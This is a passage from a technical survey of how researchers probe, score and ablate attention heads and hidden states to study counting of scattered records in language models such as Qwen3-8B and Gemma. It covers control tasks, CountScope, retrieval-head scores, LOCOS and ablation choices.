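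Shan and colleagues conjecture that attending to many needles at once accumulates noise. They acknowledge that their numbers don't establish this, and in Qwen the scatter shrinks. The shrinking distance fits better with heads that average over needles, because each additional needle then changes the average less. The noisy-estimate formula for Non-thinking accuracy, in which noise grows in proportion to the count, implies a rise of only 4.3 on this measure. That is just below both intervals, which agrees with the earlier finding that accuracy at high counts falls faster than the formula predicts.

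### Position, numbering and format

So far, the probes might be reading position rather than a count. Because the records always fill the ten slots in order, a state that carried only position would also predict the running index. A straight-line fit on position alone would reach an $R^2$ of about 0.77 if the ten slots fell at uniformly random points, and 1 if they were evenly spaced. Compared with these values, an $R^2$ of 0.827 or 0.910 is not impressive.

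Another of their tests, which removed the two sentences at the start of the prompt that explain the counting task, gives more reason for caution. The question still came after the passage, but it couldn't affect the internal states at the needles because tokens can't attend to later text. In passages with ten records, the centroids kept almost exactly the same arrangement, with a similarity of 0.9995 for Qwen and 0.9996 for Gemma on a scale where 1 means identical up to rotation and size. The arrangement therefore doesn't depend on an instruction to count. Either position or a general tendency to register repeated sentences would produce this result, which is harder to reconcile with a tally that the model starts because the prompt asks for one.

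In Thinking mode, the written trace adds further confounds. The most striking probe result comes from 30 ten-record passages for which Qwen wrote a correct, complete list in one consecutively numbered format. Shan and colleagues chose this format after inspecting the traces. Nearest-centroid classification identifies the running index from 98% of the held-out trace-item states, against 46% of the needle-end states on the same passages in Non-thinking mode. But if the trace contains "7. Seoul – 86", the probe can succeed as long as attention carries the visible 7 forward a few tokens. The fixed format also makes the running index nearly proportional to the number of tokens written.

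The advantage is much smaller without that selection. Across all traces that have one to ten records and identifiable items, with no filter for correct answers, accuracy for Qwen is 58.9% and the lead over the needle ends falls from 52 points to 13. Shan and colleagues suggest that more varied counts and formats may account for the drop. The probed layer also differs (19 instead of 31).

They also tested traces without visible numbers. For Qwen, they found ten-record traces that happened to lack numbering, and they instructed Gemma to begin every line with the same marker, "FOUND:". They also ran both models with Thinking mode off, where the models listed the records as unnumbered bullets. The table gives nearest-centroid accuracy on held-out states.

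| State and label | Setting | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle end, running index | Non-thinking | 46% | 40% |
| Trace item, running index | Thinking, selected numbered traces | 98% | not tested |
| Trace item, running index | Thinking, all parsed traces | 58.9% | 71.8% |
| Trace item, running index | Thinking, traces without numbers | 70% | 48% |
| Trace item, running index | Bullet list, Thinking off | 69.4% | 56.7% |
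| Answer state, total | Non-thinking | 67% | 58% |
| Answer state, total | Thinking | 99% | 70% |
| Answer state, total | Bullet list, Thinking off | 100% | 88% |

Qwen's 70% without numbers shows that visible numerals aren't the only source of the running index. Gemma's lower figure may mean that it relies on numerals more, but the rows also differ in layer, format and range of counts. Token position could also be a source of the index in every row. Items in the bullet lists are about six to eight tokens long, so the length of the list so far nearly determines the number of items.

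The rows for the answer state need a different caution because the label is the true total, not the total the model wrote. On 100 held-out passages in Thinking mode, Qwen answers 97% correctly and Gemma 70%, nearly the same as the probe accuracies. Gemma's lower probe accuracy may therefore reflect wrong totals in its states rather than an imprecise representation. In the bullet setting, however, the probe recovers the true total from 88% of Gemma's answer states, while Gemma writes it in only 79% of cases, so the model evidently fails to output some correct totals that the probe can recover.

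### From cities to flowers

A probe could also rely on the content of the records. To test this, Shan and colleagues fit nearest-centroid classifiers on passages about cities, then apply them without refitting to passages in which flowers or animals replace every city. If the states represent the total in the same way for all types of object, accuracy should hardly change.

In Non-thinking mode, classifier accuracy on answer states drops from 67% to 50% on flowers in Qwen and from 58% to 43% in Gemma. On animals, it is 56% in Qwen and 53% in Gemma. In Thinking mode, accuracy on answer states drops from 100% to 98% in Qwen and stays at 70% in Gemma. Classifiers for the running index at trace items transfer almost as well, with accuracy going from 58.9% to 58.6% in Qwen and from 71.8% to 70.7% in Gemma.

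The Non-thinking answer state thus mixes the total with the kind of thing counted, while the answer state after a trace seems to represent the total more generally. With 100 passages per topic, a loss of 15 or 17 points is probably real, but the difference between flowers and animals could be noise. The test rules out a probe that depends on city names, but not one that depends on position, because the flowers occupy the same slots as the cities and a list of seven flowers is about as long as a list of seven cities.

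### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a general check on whether a probe's success is due to the states or to the probe itself. Its main example is a probe that reads a word's part of speech. The control task gives each distinct word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can learn the task only by memorising words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes tag parts of speech about as accurately as small neural networks and are more selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that if selectivity is low, one cannot tell whether the probe found the property or some spurious feature.

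The control task assumes that random labels cannot be read from the representation, but a probe can easily look up a word's random tag if the representation identifies the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that scored 74.48% on such a control, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real tags, although other tests suggested that the method learned very little. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) avoids the control task by measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded given the states, including the probe's contribution to the length of the encoding.

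The direct equivalent in the counting task would assign a random number to each city. A probe that could not learn these numbers would not be memorising cities, but it could still be reading position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) has a more suitable design because it controls for position. Its probes predict whether copying a state from a reasoning chain into another run will recover the right answer, and earlier states recover it more often than later ones. One control gives all states at the same position one random label, which measures how well a probe can do from position alone. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes trained on the real labels beat this shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect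 ranking.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a related control for models that track a changing state, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. The control swaps whole label sequences between inputs. On the odd-or-even task, the control probes score about 50%, which is the accuracy possible from position alone, while the real probes score at least 99.97%.

Neither kind of shuffling would help with the passages of Shan and colleagues. Every state in the seventh slot has the label seven, so shuffling labels within a slot changes nothing. Exchanging the label sequences of two ten-record passages also changes nothing, because both sequences run from one to ten. The passages themselves have to change. Filling a random subset of the slots could put the third record in the seventh slot of one passage and the fifth record in the seventh slot of another, and a probe that read only position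 could not tell the two apart.

### Curved counts in line breaking

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies a counting task in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku where position is less of a problem. The model has to predict where the next line break comes in text with a fixed line width. It receives only tokens, so it must add up the lengths of those in the current line, compare the sum with the line width, and judge whether the next word still fits. Tokens differ in length, so the tenth token of one line may end at character 35 and the tenth token of another at character 55, which makes the character count partly independent of the token count.

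The states for successive character counts lie along a curve in a low-dimensional space. Gurnee and colleagues call this curve a manifold. Individual features respond to particular stretches of it, much as place cells in an animal's brain fire when the animal is in a particular spot. A curve can keep distant counts well apart without the ever longer vectors that a straight number line would require. Because the states lie along a curve, a probe with a single direction may miss much of their structure.

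Attention heads then "twist" the curve to estimate how much room is left in the line. A circle gives a simplified picture of how this could work. Put the current character count $c$ at angle $\omega c$ and the line width $w$ at angle $\omega w$. If the query and key matrices together rotate one of them by $\omega d$, the attention score becomes proportional to

$$\cos\big(\omega(w-c-d)\big),$$

which peaks when exactly $d$ characters remain. Heads with different values of $d$ respond at different distances from the edge. The model arranges its estimates of the remaining room and of the next word's length at right angles, so that a straight boundary separates the cases in which the word fits from those in which it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues support this account with interventions on the states. They also found character sequences that disrupt the count and mislead the model about where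 the line ends, which they compare to visual illusions.

This result goes beyond probing because it specifies what later components do with the curve. Follow-up work has found similar structure in other models, with limits. *Chasing the counting manifold in open LLMs* reports features in open models that peak at particular positions in the line. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* describes an ordered curve in a small transformer trained on line breaks, which forms just as the model begins to predict accurately. Removing the subspace that carries the count does no harm early in training, but does more as the curve takes shape.

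However, a good fit over a limited range can be misleading. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fits a helix to the states for different character counts, but over the full range of 20 to 300 characters, the helix explains only 18% of the variance in the original model. Training a model to match the helix raised this to 34%, but its line breaks were off by 7.3 characters. A model trained on the task itself was off by 4.6, although the helix explained only 19% of the variance in its states. A closer fit to the helix evidently doesn't guarantee better counting. This is a reason not to infer too much from the curve formed by Shan and colleagues' ten centroids, which cover a far shorter range and come with no explanation of what in the model reads them.

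### CountScope

A trained probe may pick up a correlate of the count that the model does not use. Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, used the model itself to decode the state. They first tried the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate state, and the tuned lens, which adds a learned correction for each layer, but both were too noisy for digits.

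The tool CountScope uses two prompts. The first contains a list, such as "apple, apple, apple, apple, apple". The second is nearly blank, with just a placeholder item and a question about how many items there are. The researcher runs the model on the list, stores the activations at one item, say the fifth apple, and inserts them at the placeholder in the second prompt. The model then completes that prompt as usual. If it gives "5" a high probability even though the second prompt contains only one item, the inserted activations must have contained the count.

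For lists of up to nine identical fruits, with the question placed first, Qwen2.5 assigns the correct running index a probability of 1.00 at the first five items and at least 0.84 at the rest. When all the fruits differ, the probability falls from 1.00 at the third item to 0.57 at the fifth and 0.07 at the seventh. Instead, each comma from the second onward encodes the index of the next item, so the seventh comma encodes eight, with a probability of 0.93 in the mixed lists. Hasani and colleagues confirmed that the model depends on the commas by replacing every comma's activations with those of the first. This lowered the probability of the correct total by 0.75 for identical fruits and 0.97 for mixed ones.

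They also traced how the count builds up. When they transferred activations only up to a certain layer and let the model compute the rest, small counts became readable from about layer 5, but a count of nine became readable only at about layer 16. They infer that depth limits how far a model can count. The limit can't be about one extra layer per item, because the strongest models tested by Dai and Fan count hundreds of identical letters.

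Further experiments suggest that the number behaves like a running counter. Hasani and colleagues copied the last $k$ items of one list over the first $k$ items of another. If the source has five items, the target has four, and $k=2$, the third item of the target then counts as six, and the final answer should be $5+4-2=7$. With the question first, Qwen2.5 gives the predicted answer an average probability of 0.82 at $k=2$ and 0.00 at $k=1$. The published effect score for $k=1$ is still 0.23, because it also gives credit when the original answer becomes less likely, so disrupting that answer can raise the score even if the predicted answer doesn't become more likely. With the question after the list, the predicted answer's probability is only 0.10 even at $k=2$. The counter in these lists evidently depends on the task being stated in advance, unlike the arrangement of needle ends in the long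 passages.

When the final items of two lists are swapped, the answer matches the source list's length if the inserted item comes from a longer list, but tends to be one less than the target list's length if it comes from a shorter one. The model therefore doesn't simply read the last number, and seems to take the highest number still present. In mixed lists grouped by fruit, the count restarts for each group. After two apples, three oranges and four more apples, the count at the last apple is four, although a single orange between apples does not cause a restart.

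CountScope gives stronger evidence than a trained probe for two reasons. It isn't fitted to labels, so it can't memorise them or pick up a chance correlation among thousands of coordinates. It also uses the model's own later layers to turn the state into a number, which shows that those layers can use the information.

The test still assumes that the model reads the transferred state in the blank prompt as it would in the original one. A correct answer shows that the model can use the number in that state, but in the original list it may take the answer from somewhere else, such as a comma. A wrong answer is equally ambiguous, since the state may contain the count in a form the model can't use in the new prompt. An answer of "1" is weak evidence in any case, because a single placeholder would produce it even if the transfer carried no information. The test also doesn't separate count from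 position, because the fifth item in a plain list is also in fifth position, and the model could convert that position into a number when asked.

It is not known whether these results extend to scattered records. The 2026 conference version of *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* adds a test on free-form text, where the correct index receives an average probability of 0.81 and each wrong one 0.02. But these texts repeat a single word up to five times in short phrases. In the passages of Shan and colleagues, ten different cities lie about a thousand tokens apart, with no commas to mark the items. If three oranges are enough to restart the count of apples, several pages of essay between records might also disrupt this kind of counter.

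## Scoring attention heads for retrieval

A probe can recover a count from an internal state without showing how the count got there. Information about the records reaches the answer query only through attention heads, so researchers also want to know which heads read the records. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads, too many to intervene on every combination, so researchers first rank them with a score computed from ordinary runs.

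### Heads that copy

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, introduced a score for how often a head copies. Suppose the model has to say which city scored 86, and writes "Seoul". A head gets credit for that token if its highest attention weight at that moment falls on "Seoul" inside the needle. Let $k$ be the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set of tokens that head $h$ copies in this way. The retrieval score is

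$$\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|},$$

so a head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9.

Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 needle tests per model, on texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called any head above 0.1 a retrieval head. In models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families of the time, 3% to 6% of heads qualified, while 45% to 73% never copied anything. Masking the top 50 heads, about 5% of the total, lowered every model's score on the needle test to below 50, while masking random other heads lowered scores far less.

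Retrieval failed in stages as more retrieval heads were masked. One needle was a sentence that described eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best way to spend time in San Francisco. With some heads masked, the model might still mention the sandwich but leave out the park, and with more masked it invented an answer. Evidently, different heads carry different parts of the same sentence, and the weaker heads partly compensate for the loss of the stronger ones.

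The number of heads that count as retrieval heads depends on the score threshold. *From Interpretability to Performance* (Ma and Okazaki, 2026) applied the score to newer models, keeping a threshold of 0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B but using 0.05 for Qwen3-8B after pilot experiments. It also found that Qwen3's retrieval scores are less concentrated in a few heads. Ma and Okazaki then trained each model to prefer its normal answers to those it gave with its retrieval heads masked. At 128,000 tokens, this raised Llama's score on a long-context benchmark by 2.28 points but Qwen's by only 0.89. For Qwen, masking random heads during training instead worked slightly better at that length but clearly worse on shorter texts. Retrieval heads may therefore stand out less in Qwen3-8B, one of the two models in the main counting experiments, than in the models of 2024.

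### Retrieval without copying

A copying score is a poor measure of how much a head contributes to counting, because the total isn't written in any record for the head to copy. If the correct total is eight and the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, a head could even get credit by accident for attending to the 8 in Seoul's score of 86.

The same difficulty arises whenever the answer depends on a passage's meaning. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, computed the copying score on NoLiMa, a needle benchmark whose questions the model can't answer by matching words. The top head's average score was 0.97 on standard needle tests and 0.03 on NoLiMa. They attribute the gap to the scoring rule, since on NoLiMa the token a head attends to in the needle is rarely the token the model writes.

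Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, dropped the copying requirement. Their score starts from the tokens of the question and ignores the answer. For a question $q$ and the set $D^*$ of passages that contain the evidence, it is

$$\text{QRscore}_h(q)=\frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{d\in D^*}\sum_{s\in q}\sum_{t\in d}A_h(s,t),$$

where $A_h(s,t)$ is head $h$'s attention from token $s$ to token $t$. A head scores 0.3 if the average question token puts 30% of its attention on the evidence, whatever the model writes afterwards. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the artificial needle test with 70 examples from a more natural long-context question-answering task.

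In Llama-3.1-8B, masking the 32 heads with the highest query-focused scores made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Masking the top 32 copying heads did much less harm, even though the copying ranking came from needle tests and the query-focused ranking did not. Because Zhang and colleagues changed both the formula and the data, this comparison doesn't show which change helped find the more important heads.

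The two top-32 lists share eight heads, while two random lists of 32 from this model's roughly 1,000 heads would share about one. The top-64 lists share 32 heads, where chance would give four. The two scores differ more in how they rank the heads involved in retrieval than in which heads they identify, although Zhang and colleagues interpret the small overlap between the top-32 lists as a sign of distinct roles.

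### Broad retrieval

The total attention on the evidence doesn't show how many records a head reads. A head that places 0.5 of its attention on one record out of ten gets the same query-focused score as a head that places 0.05 on each of the ten. Shan and colleagues therefore include breadth in their score for Non-thinking mode. At the answer query, let $m_j$ be a head's attention on all tokens of needle $j$. The total over the $N$ needles is $M=\sum_j m_j$, and needle $j$ receives the share $p_j=m_j/M$. The broad retrieval score is

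$$B=\frac{M\exp(H)}{N},\qquad H=-\sum_{j=1}^{N}p_j\log p_j.$$

$H$ is the entropy of the shares. It is zero if one needle receives all the attention and $\log N$ if all needles receive the same amount. Its exponential, which ranges from 1 to $N$, is the effective number of needles attended to. Dividing this number by $N$ gives the effective coverage, and $B$ is the total attention multiplied by this coverage.

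Take four needles with attention 0.2, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05. The total is 0.5 and the shares are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy is

$$H=-2(0.4\log 0.4)-2(0.1\log 0.1)\approx 1.19,$$

so the effective number of needles is $e^{1.19}\approx 3.3$ and the coverage is 82%. This gives $B\approx 0.41$. If the same total of 0.5 falls on a single needle, $B$ is only 0.125.

| Attention on four needles | Total $M$ | Effective number | Coverage | $B$ |
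|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 on each | 0.5 | 4.0 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 82% | 0.41 |
| 0.167 on three, 0 on the fourth | 0.5 | 3.0 | 75% | 0.38 |
| 0.35, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 64% | 0.32 |
| 0.5 on one, 0 on the rest | 0.5 | 1.0 | 25% | 0.125 |
| 0.002 on each | 0.008 | 4.0 | 100% | 0.008 |

The bottom row shows a head that spreads its attention evenly over 10,000 tokens, regardless of content. Each record is about 20 tokens long and receives 0.002 of the attention, so coverage is perfect, but the tiny total keeps $B$ close to zero. In the third and fourth rows, a head that gives one record no attention scores higher than a head that attends to all four but most strongly to one, although missing a record is the more serious fault in counting. A coverage of 80% therefore doesn't mean that a head attends to four records in five.

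Shan and colleagues computed $B$ on 180 passages of about 10,000 tokens with two to ten records. In Gemma-4-E4B, they scored only the 56 heads in layers with global attention, which can attend to the whole text. They selected the top 32 heads in Qwen3-8B and the top six in Gemma for causal tests. The selected heads' effective coverage averaged 81.2% in Qwen and 80.3% in Gemma, while a head that always attended to a single record would average 21% on these passages. However, $B$ rewards coverage, so high averages were likely and mainly reflect how the heads were selected. Individual heads also favour certain positions in the text.

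High-scoring heads lie mainly in layers 22 to 29 of Qwen's 36 and layers 30 to 36 of Gemma's 42. Probes recover the running index at the needles most accurately in earlier layers, and the total at the answer query most accurately within these ranges. This order is consistent with the heads carrying information from the needles to the answer query, but the scores are not enough to confirm that they do.

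Broad attention also does not guarantee a correct total. Shan and colleagues kept passages in the ranking whether or not the model answered correctly. On ten other passages with ten records each, neither model ever gave the right total in Non-thinking mode.

Averaging $B$ over passages also hides whether $M$ rises with the number of records, which is one way a head could convey the total. Plotting $M$ against the number of records for each head would show whether it does.

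The score also needs careful interpretation when the model must count only the city records among ten records about cities and flowers. Shan and colleagues compute $B$ over all ten, so a head that attended evenly to three city records and ignored seven flower records would have a coverage of only 30%, even though it did what the question requires. A head with a high $B$ here finds records of any kind, and the selection by category may happen elsewhere.

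### Targeted retrieval

In Thinking mode, the model needs one record at a time. Let $q_k$ be the token position just before the model writes trace item $k$, and let $S_k$ be the needle span of the corresponding record in the passage. The targeted retrieval score is simply the attention on that span:

$$T_h(q_k,S_k)=\sum_{s\in S_k}A_h(q_k,s).$$

If the model has listed Seoul and is about to write "Beijing", a head that places 0.6 of its attention on the Beijing record has $T=0.6$. $T$ counts attention anywhere in the record, whereas the copying score would require the highest weight to fall on the word "Beijing". A head can therefore have a high $T$ because it retrieves the city's score or the record's boundary.

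In one ten-record passage, head 30 in layer 25 of Qwen placed 92%, 89% and 90% of its needle attention on the correct record just before the third, fourth and fifth trace items. These percentages exclude attention to all other text, so a head that put 0.02 of its total attention on needles, including 0.018 on the next one, would also reach 90%, with a $T$ of only 0.018. Shan and colleagues use the percentages to illustrate the pattern and the raw $T$ to score heads. They chose this passage because it had a complete trace, so it isn't a random sample.

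They averaged $T$ over trace items and then over passages, and selected 128 heads in Qwen and six in Gemma for causal tests. These head counts come from earlier exploratory work and don't mark a natural boundary between retrieval heads and the rest. The 128 heads are 11% of Qwen's heads, compared with the 3% selected with $B$. The scores are not directly comparable between the models. The measurement comes after the item's number in Qwen's traces and at the end of the previous item in Gemma's. Only 15 of the 20 passages produced a suitable trace for Qwen, compared with 19 for Gemma.

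A high $T$ shows that a head attends to the next record, but not how it locates that record. The head could use the last city in the trace, the written number or an internal counter. The same two scores also identify broad and targeted heads in small transformers trained from scratch with and without traces.

### What a head writes

All the scores so far use only attention weights, so a head can score highly by attending to a needle even if it writes nothing relevant to the answer. In an illustration by Gema and colleagues, the correct answer is the name "Yuki", and two heads attend to the words "Eiffel Tower" in the needle. Ranking by attention puts head A first because it gives these words a weight of 0.30, compared with 0.08 for head B. But head A writes nothing that favours "Yuki", while head B strongly raises the logit of "Yuki".

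Gema and colleagues' method, logit-contribution scoring (LOCOS), measures what a head writes towards the correct answer token $y$. With $x_j$ the vector at position $j$, $a_j$ the head's attention on it and $u_y$ the unembedding vector for $y$, the contribution from position $j$ is

$$\phi_j=a_j\,(x_jW_VW_O)\cdot u_y.$$

This contribution is zero if the head ignores the position, or if what it writes from there is at right angles to the answer direction. For a needle of $n$ tokens in an input of $L$ tokens, the score at one answer token is

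$$\sum_{j\in\text{needle}}\phi_j-\frac{n}{L-n}\sum_{j\notin\text{needle}}\phi_j.$$

The second term is the average contribution of a stretch of other text as long as the needle. Subtracting it removes the effect of heads that raise the answer's logit no matter what they attend to. LOCOS then averages over answer tokens, using only questions the model answers at least roughly correctly.

Gema and colleagues give a worked example with invented numbers, in which a 12-token needle sits in a 3,000-token context. The needle contributes 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki" and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total. Scaled to 12 tokens, the 58.3 becomes 0.23, and subtracting this from 4.7 gives a score of about 4.5. The head scores well only because the needle contributes far more per token, and the score does not reflect that the rest of the text contributes about twelve times as much overall.

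To test the ranking, they replaced each top head's query vector with its average over other texts, which makes the head's attention nearly uniform but leaves its value and output matrices unchanged. They then scored the model's answers to 800 further NoLiMa questions, on texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, using ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, which scores 0.401 with no heads altered.

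| Heads neutralised in Qwen3-8B | ROUGE-L after 50 heads |
|---|---|
| Top heads by LOCOS | 0.000 |
| Top heads by attention alone, with the same contrast | 0.148 |
| Top heads by copying score, from standard needle tests | 0.292 |
| Top heads by copying score, from NoLiMa | 0.337 |

Neutralising random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402 for every number of heads tested. Neutralising five heads selected by LOCOS lowered it to 0.321, while neutralising five copying heads identified by standard needle tests left it at 0.406.

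Gema and colleagues emphasise the comparison between 0.000 and 0.292, but the attention-only row is more informative because it isolates the effect of measuring what heads write. By that comparison, about half of the advantage over the copying score comes from better use of attention and half from the projection onto the answer. The benefit also varies by model. Neutralising LOCOS heads did clearly more damage than neutralising attention-only heads in Qwen3-32B (0.077 against 0.346) and about the same in Qwen3-14B. In Gemma-3-27B it did less damage, with 20 LOCOS heads lowering the score only to 0.369 and 20 attention-only heads lowering it to 0.118.

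Disabling heads chosen for raising the correct answer's logit should lower that logit whether or not the heads retrieve anything, so the test may be circular. Gema and colleagues therefore also neutralised the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as supporting the answer mainly from outside the needle, and performance hardly changed. This is useful evidence, but a head can also get a negative score when its contribution from the needle lowers the answer's logit, and neutralising such a head should not hurt performance.

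The tests of other abilities are more persuasive. Neutralising the LOCOS heads left simple arithmetic and recall of well-known facts near normal levels. In Qwen3-8B, neutralising them lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which involves tracking objects through a long story. The heads are therefore not needed for everything the model does. But across six models and these two benchmarks, LOCOS picked the most damaging set of heads in only six of twelve cases.

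Gema and colleagues did not test counting, and their method would need changes to apply to it. All the record spans would have to count as the needle; otherwise, nine of the ten records would enter the score as irrelevant text. A head that only signals that a numeral comes next would raise the logits of "8" and "9" alike, so the score should use the difference between those logits. Scoring only correct answers would also leave almost no ten-record passages in Non-thinking mode.

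LOCOS also favours late layers because it measures only the direct path from a head to the output. In Qwen3-8B, its top ten groups of heads lie in layers 30 to 35 (counting from one), just above the main range for broad retrieval. Those heads may well take part in retrieval, but a head in layer 23 that passes record information to a later head or feed-forward block could be essential and still score low. Activation patching also placed the most important heads in the upper layers, but only two of its top ten in Qwen3-8B were in the LOCOS top ten. Gema and colleagues therefore treat the selected heads as important collectively rather than individually.

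### One head, several jobs

A retrieval score describes a head's behavior only on the texts used to compute it. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool from Anthropic for examining heads across a broad range of text. The paper re-examines a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that Gurnee and colleagues had studied in the line-breaking task. The head attends from one line break to the previous one and, together with character-counting heads in the layer below, computes the width of the line.

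The head also has two unrelated behaviours. The tokenizer splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. It does the same with long words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours, so Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the behaviours are distinct. In a fixed prompt, the head attends strongly within the years 1000 to 1986 but not within later ones. This cutoff was not apparent from the attention patterns or the analysis of individual examples.

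Other heads do a single job that is more general than the task used to study them. One head was first studied on multiple-choice questions, but none of its top examples in ordinary text were of that kind. It seems to find and copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant. If a head with a high $B$ works this way, it isn't specific to counting and might help answer any question about the records.

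Luger and colleagues also found a case where the word a head attends to reveals little about the information it reads there. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a", and the later head responded to the mismatch between the two countries. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

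This matters for $B$ and $T$ because both measure only attention to the record itself. If an early head moves information about a record to the full stop after it or to the next sentence, a later head can collect it there and still score zero. Hasani and colleagues found something similar in short lists, where commas carried the count. A low score therefore doesn't rule a head out, and a high one makes it a candidate for causal tests. Those tests also need to check for side effects. If a head that reads the records also joins the parts of split words, removing it could garble the city names in a trace and make the total wrong, even if the head never carried a count.

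## Ablation: removing heads and directions

A high retrieval score shows that a head attends to the records. To test whether the head is needed for counting, researchers remove its output and check whether the count changes. Ablation always replaces the output with another vector, which may be all zeros, because every later layer takes the sum of all earlier outputs as input. The choice of replacement can change the result a great deal.

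### What replaces the head

Suppose a head writes $c+Nd$ at the answer query of a passage with $N$ records. The vector $c$ is the same for every passage and might signal that a numeral comes next, while the direction $d$ carries the count. The table shows what the head would contribute on a ten-record passage under the usual kinds of ablation.

| Replacement | Head's contribution |
|---|---|
| None | $c+10d$ |
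| Zero ablation | $0$ |
| Mean ablation, over passages with one to ten records | $c+5.5d$ |
| Mean ablation, over ten-record passages only | $c+10d$ |
| Resample ablation, from a passage with three records | $c+3d$ |
| Counterfactual ablation, from the same passage without records | $c$ |

Only zero ablation also deletes $c$. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for the model, so zeroing even an irrelevant head can do harm. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that, as a result, its reduced models had to keep more components to perform well with zero ablation.

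The effect of mean ablation depends on the reference texts. In this example, an average over ten-record passages does not remove the count, because the count is part of the average. Resample ablation inserts a specific wrong count, so its effect varies with the passage that supplies the replacement.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) divide the damage from ablation into deletion, which is the loss of information about the input, and spoofing, which occurs when the replacement makes the input look like a different one or unlike any the model has encountered. To isolate deletion, they replace the component's output with the constant that does the least damage. Random replacements drawn independently of the input can't do better on average, because the mean loss over many constants is never below the smallest. Any damage beyond that minimum must therefore come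 from spoofing.

They tested this in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, the best constant caused 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. The choice of ablation also affects which components look important. The ranking by counterfactual ablation had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking by zero ablation and 0.83 with the ranking by mean ablation. These results are for short sentences and a small model, but they are a good reason to distrust the exact size of any zero-ablation effect.

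A less drastic option is to change only the head's attention pattern. Gema and colleagues did this by making attention nearly uniform, and *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) makes it exactly uniform over all positions up to the current one. The head can no longer give records more weight than other tokens, but its output still depends on the text, so this is a partial ablation under Li and Janson's definitions.

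### Removing heads under controlled conditions

Shan and colleagues use zero ablation in all their head experiments. For Non-thinking mode, they remove the broad retrieval heads already selected (32 in Qwen3-8B and six in Gemma-4-E4B) at the answer query on 100 new passages. Selecting the heads beforehand avoids favouring those whose removal happens to do a lot of damage on the test passages. They also vary the number of heads removed, from one to 32.

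For comparison, they remove three random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set. Matching by layer matters because the same disturbance can have different effects early and late in the network. The sets aren't matched on output size, however, so if the selected heads write longer vectors than the random ones, zeroing them disturbs the residual stream more, whatever the vectors contain.

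The Thinking-mode ablation uses ten traces per model, one for each new random seed. It begins just before the model writes the last record, and the heads stay off for every later token, up to 512 tokens. The selected sets are the targeted retrieval heads, 128 in Qwen and six in Gemma, and the random sets exclude them. Every trace has visible numbering and leads to a correct total in the unmodified run.

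| Effect of removal | Qwen, selected | Qwen, random | Gemma, selected | Gemma, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking: change in the count, as a share of $N$ | 54.5% | 4.0% | 24.7% | 6.0% |
| Non-thinking: correct answers that become wrong | 67.5% | 8.8% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| Thinking: rise in next-item failures, in points | 60 | 10 | 80 | 6.7 |
| Thinking: rise in wrong totals, in points | 100 | 36.7 | 100 | 56.7 |

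The Non-thinking passages contain only one to five records, a range in which the models often succeed: Qwen was right on 87 of the 100 and Gemma on 63. The change in the count is $|\hat N_{\text{ablated}}-\hat N_{\text{clean}}|/N$, where $\hat N$ is the number the model writes. If every answer moved by exactly one, this measure would average

$$\frac{1}{5}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\frac14+\frac15\right)\approx 46\%.$$

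Qwen's 54.5% is thus slightly more than one unit per answer, and Gemma's 24.7% is about half of that. The measure treats all changes alike, including those that correct a wrong answer, so the share of correct answers lost is also useful.

By either measure, the selected heads matter far more than random ones. Yet a third of Qwen's correct answers and two thirds of Gemma's remain correct when these heads are removed, so other heads must supply enough information for at least some small counts. The experiment also can't explain why immediate answers fail on passages with ten records, because none of its passages has more than five records.

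### Masking to the end of the trace

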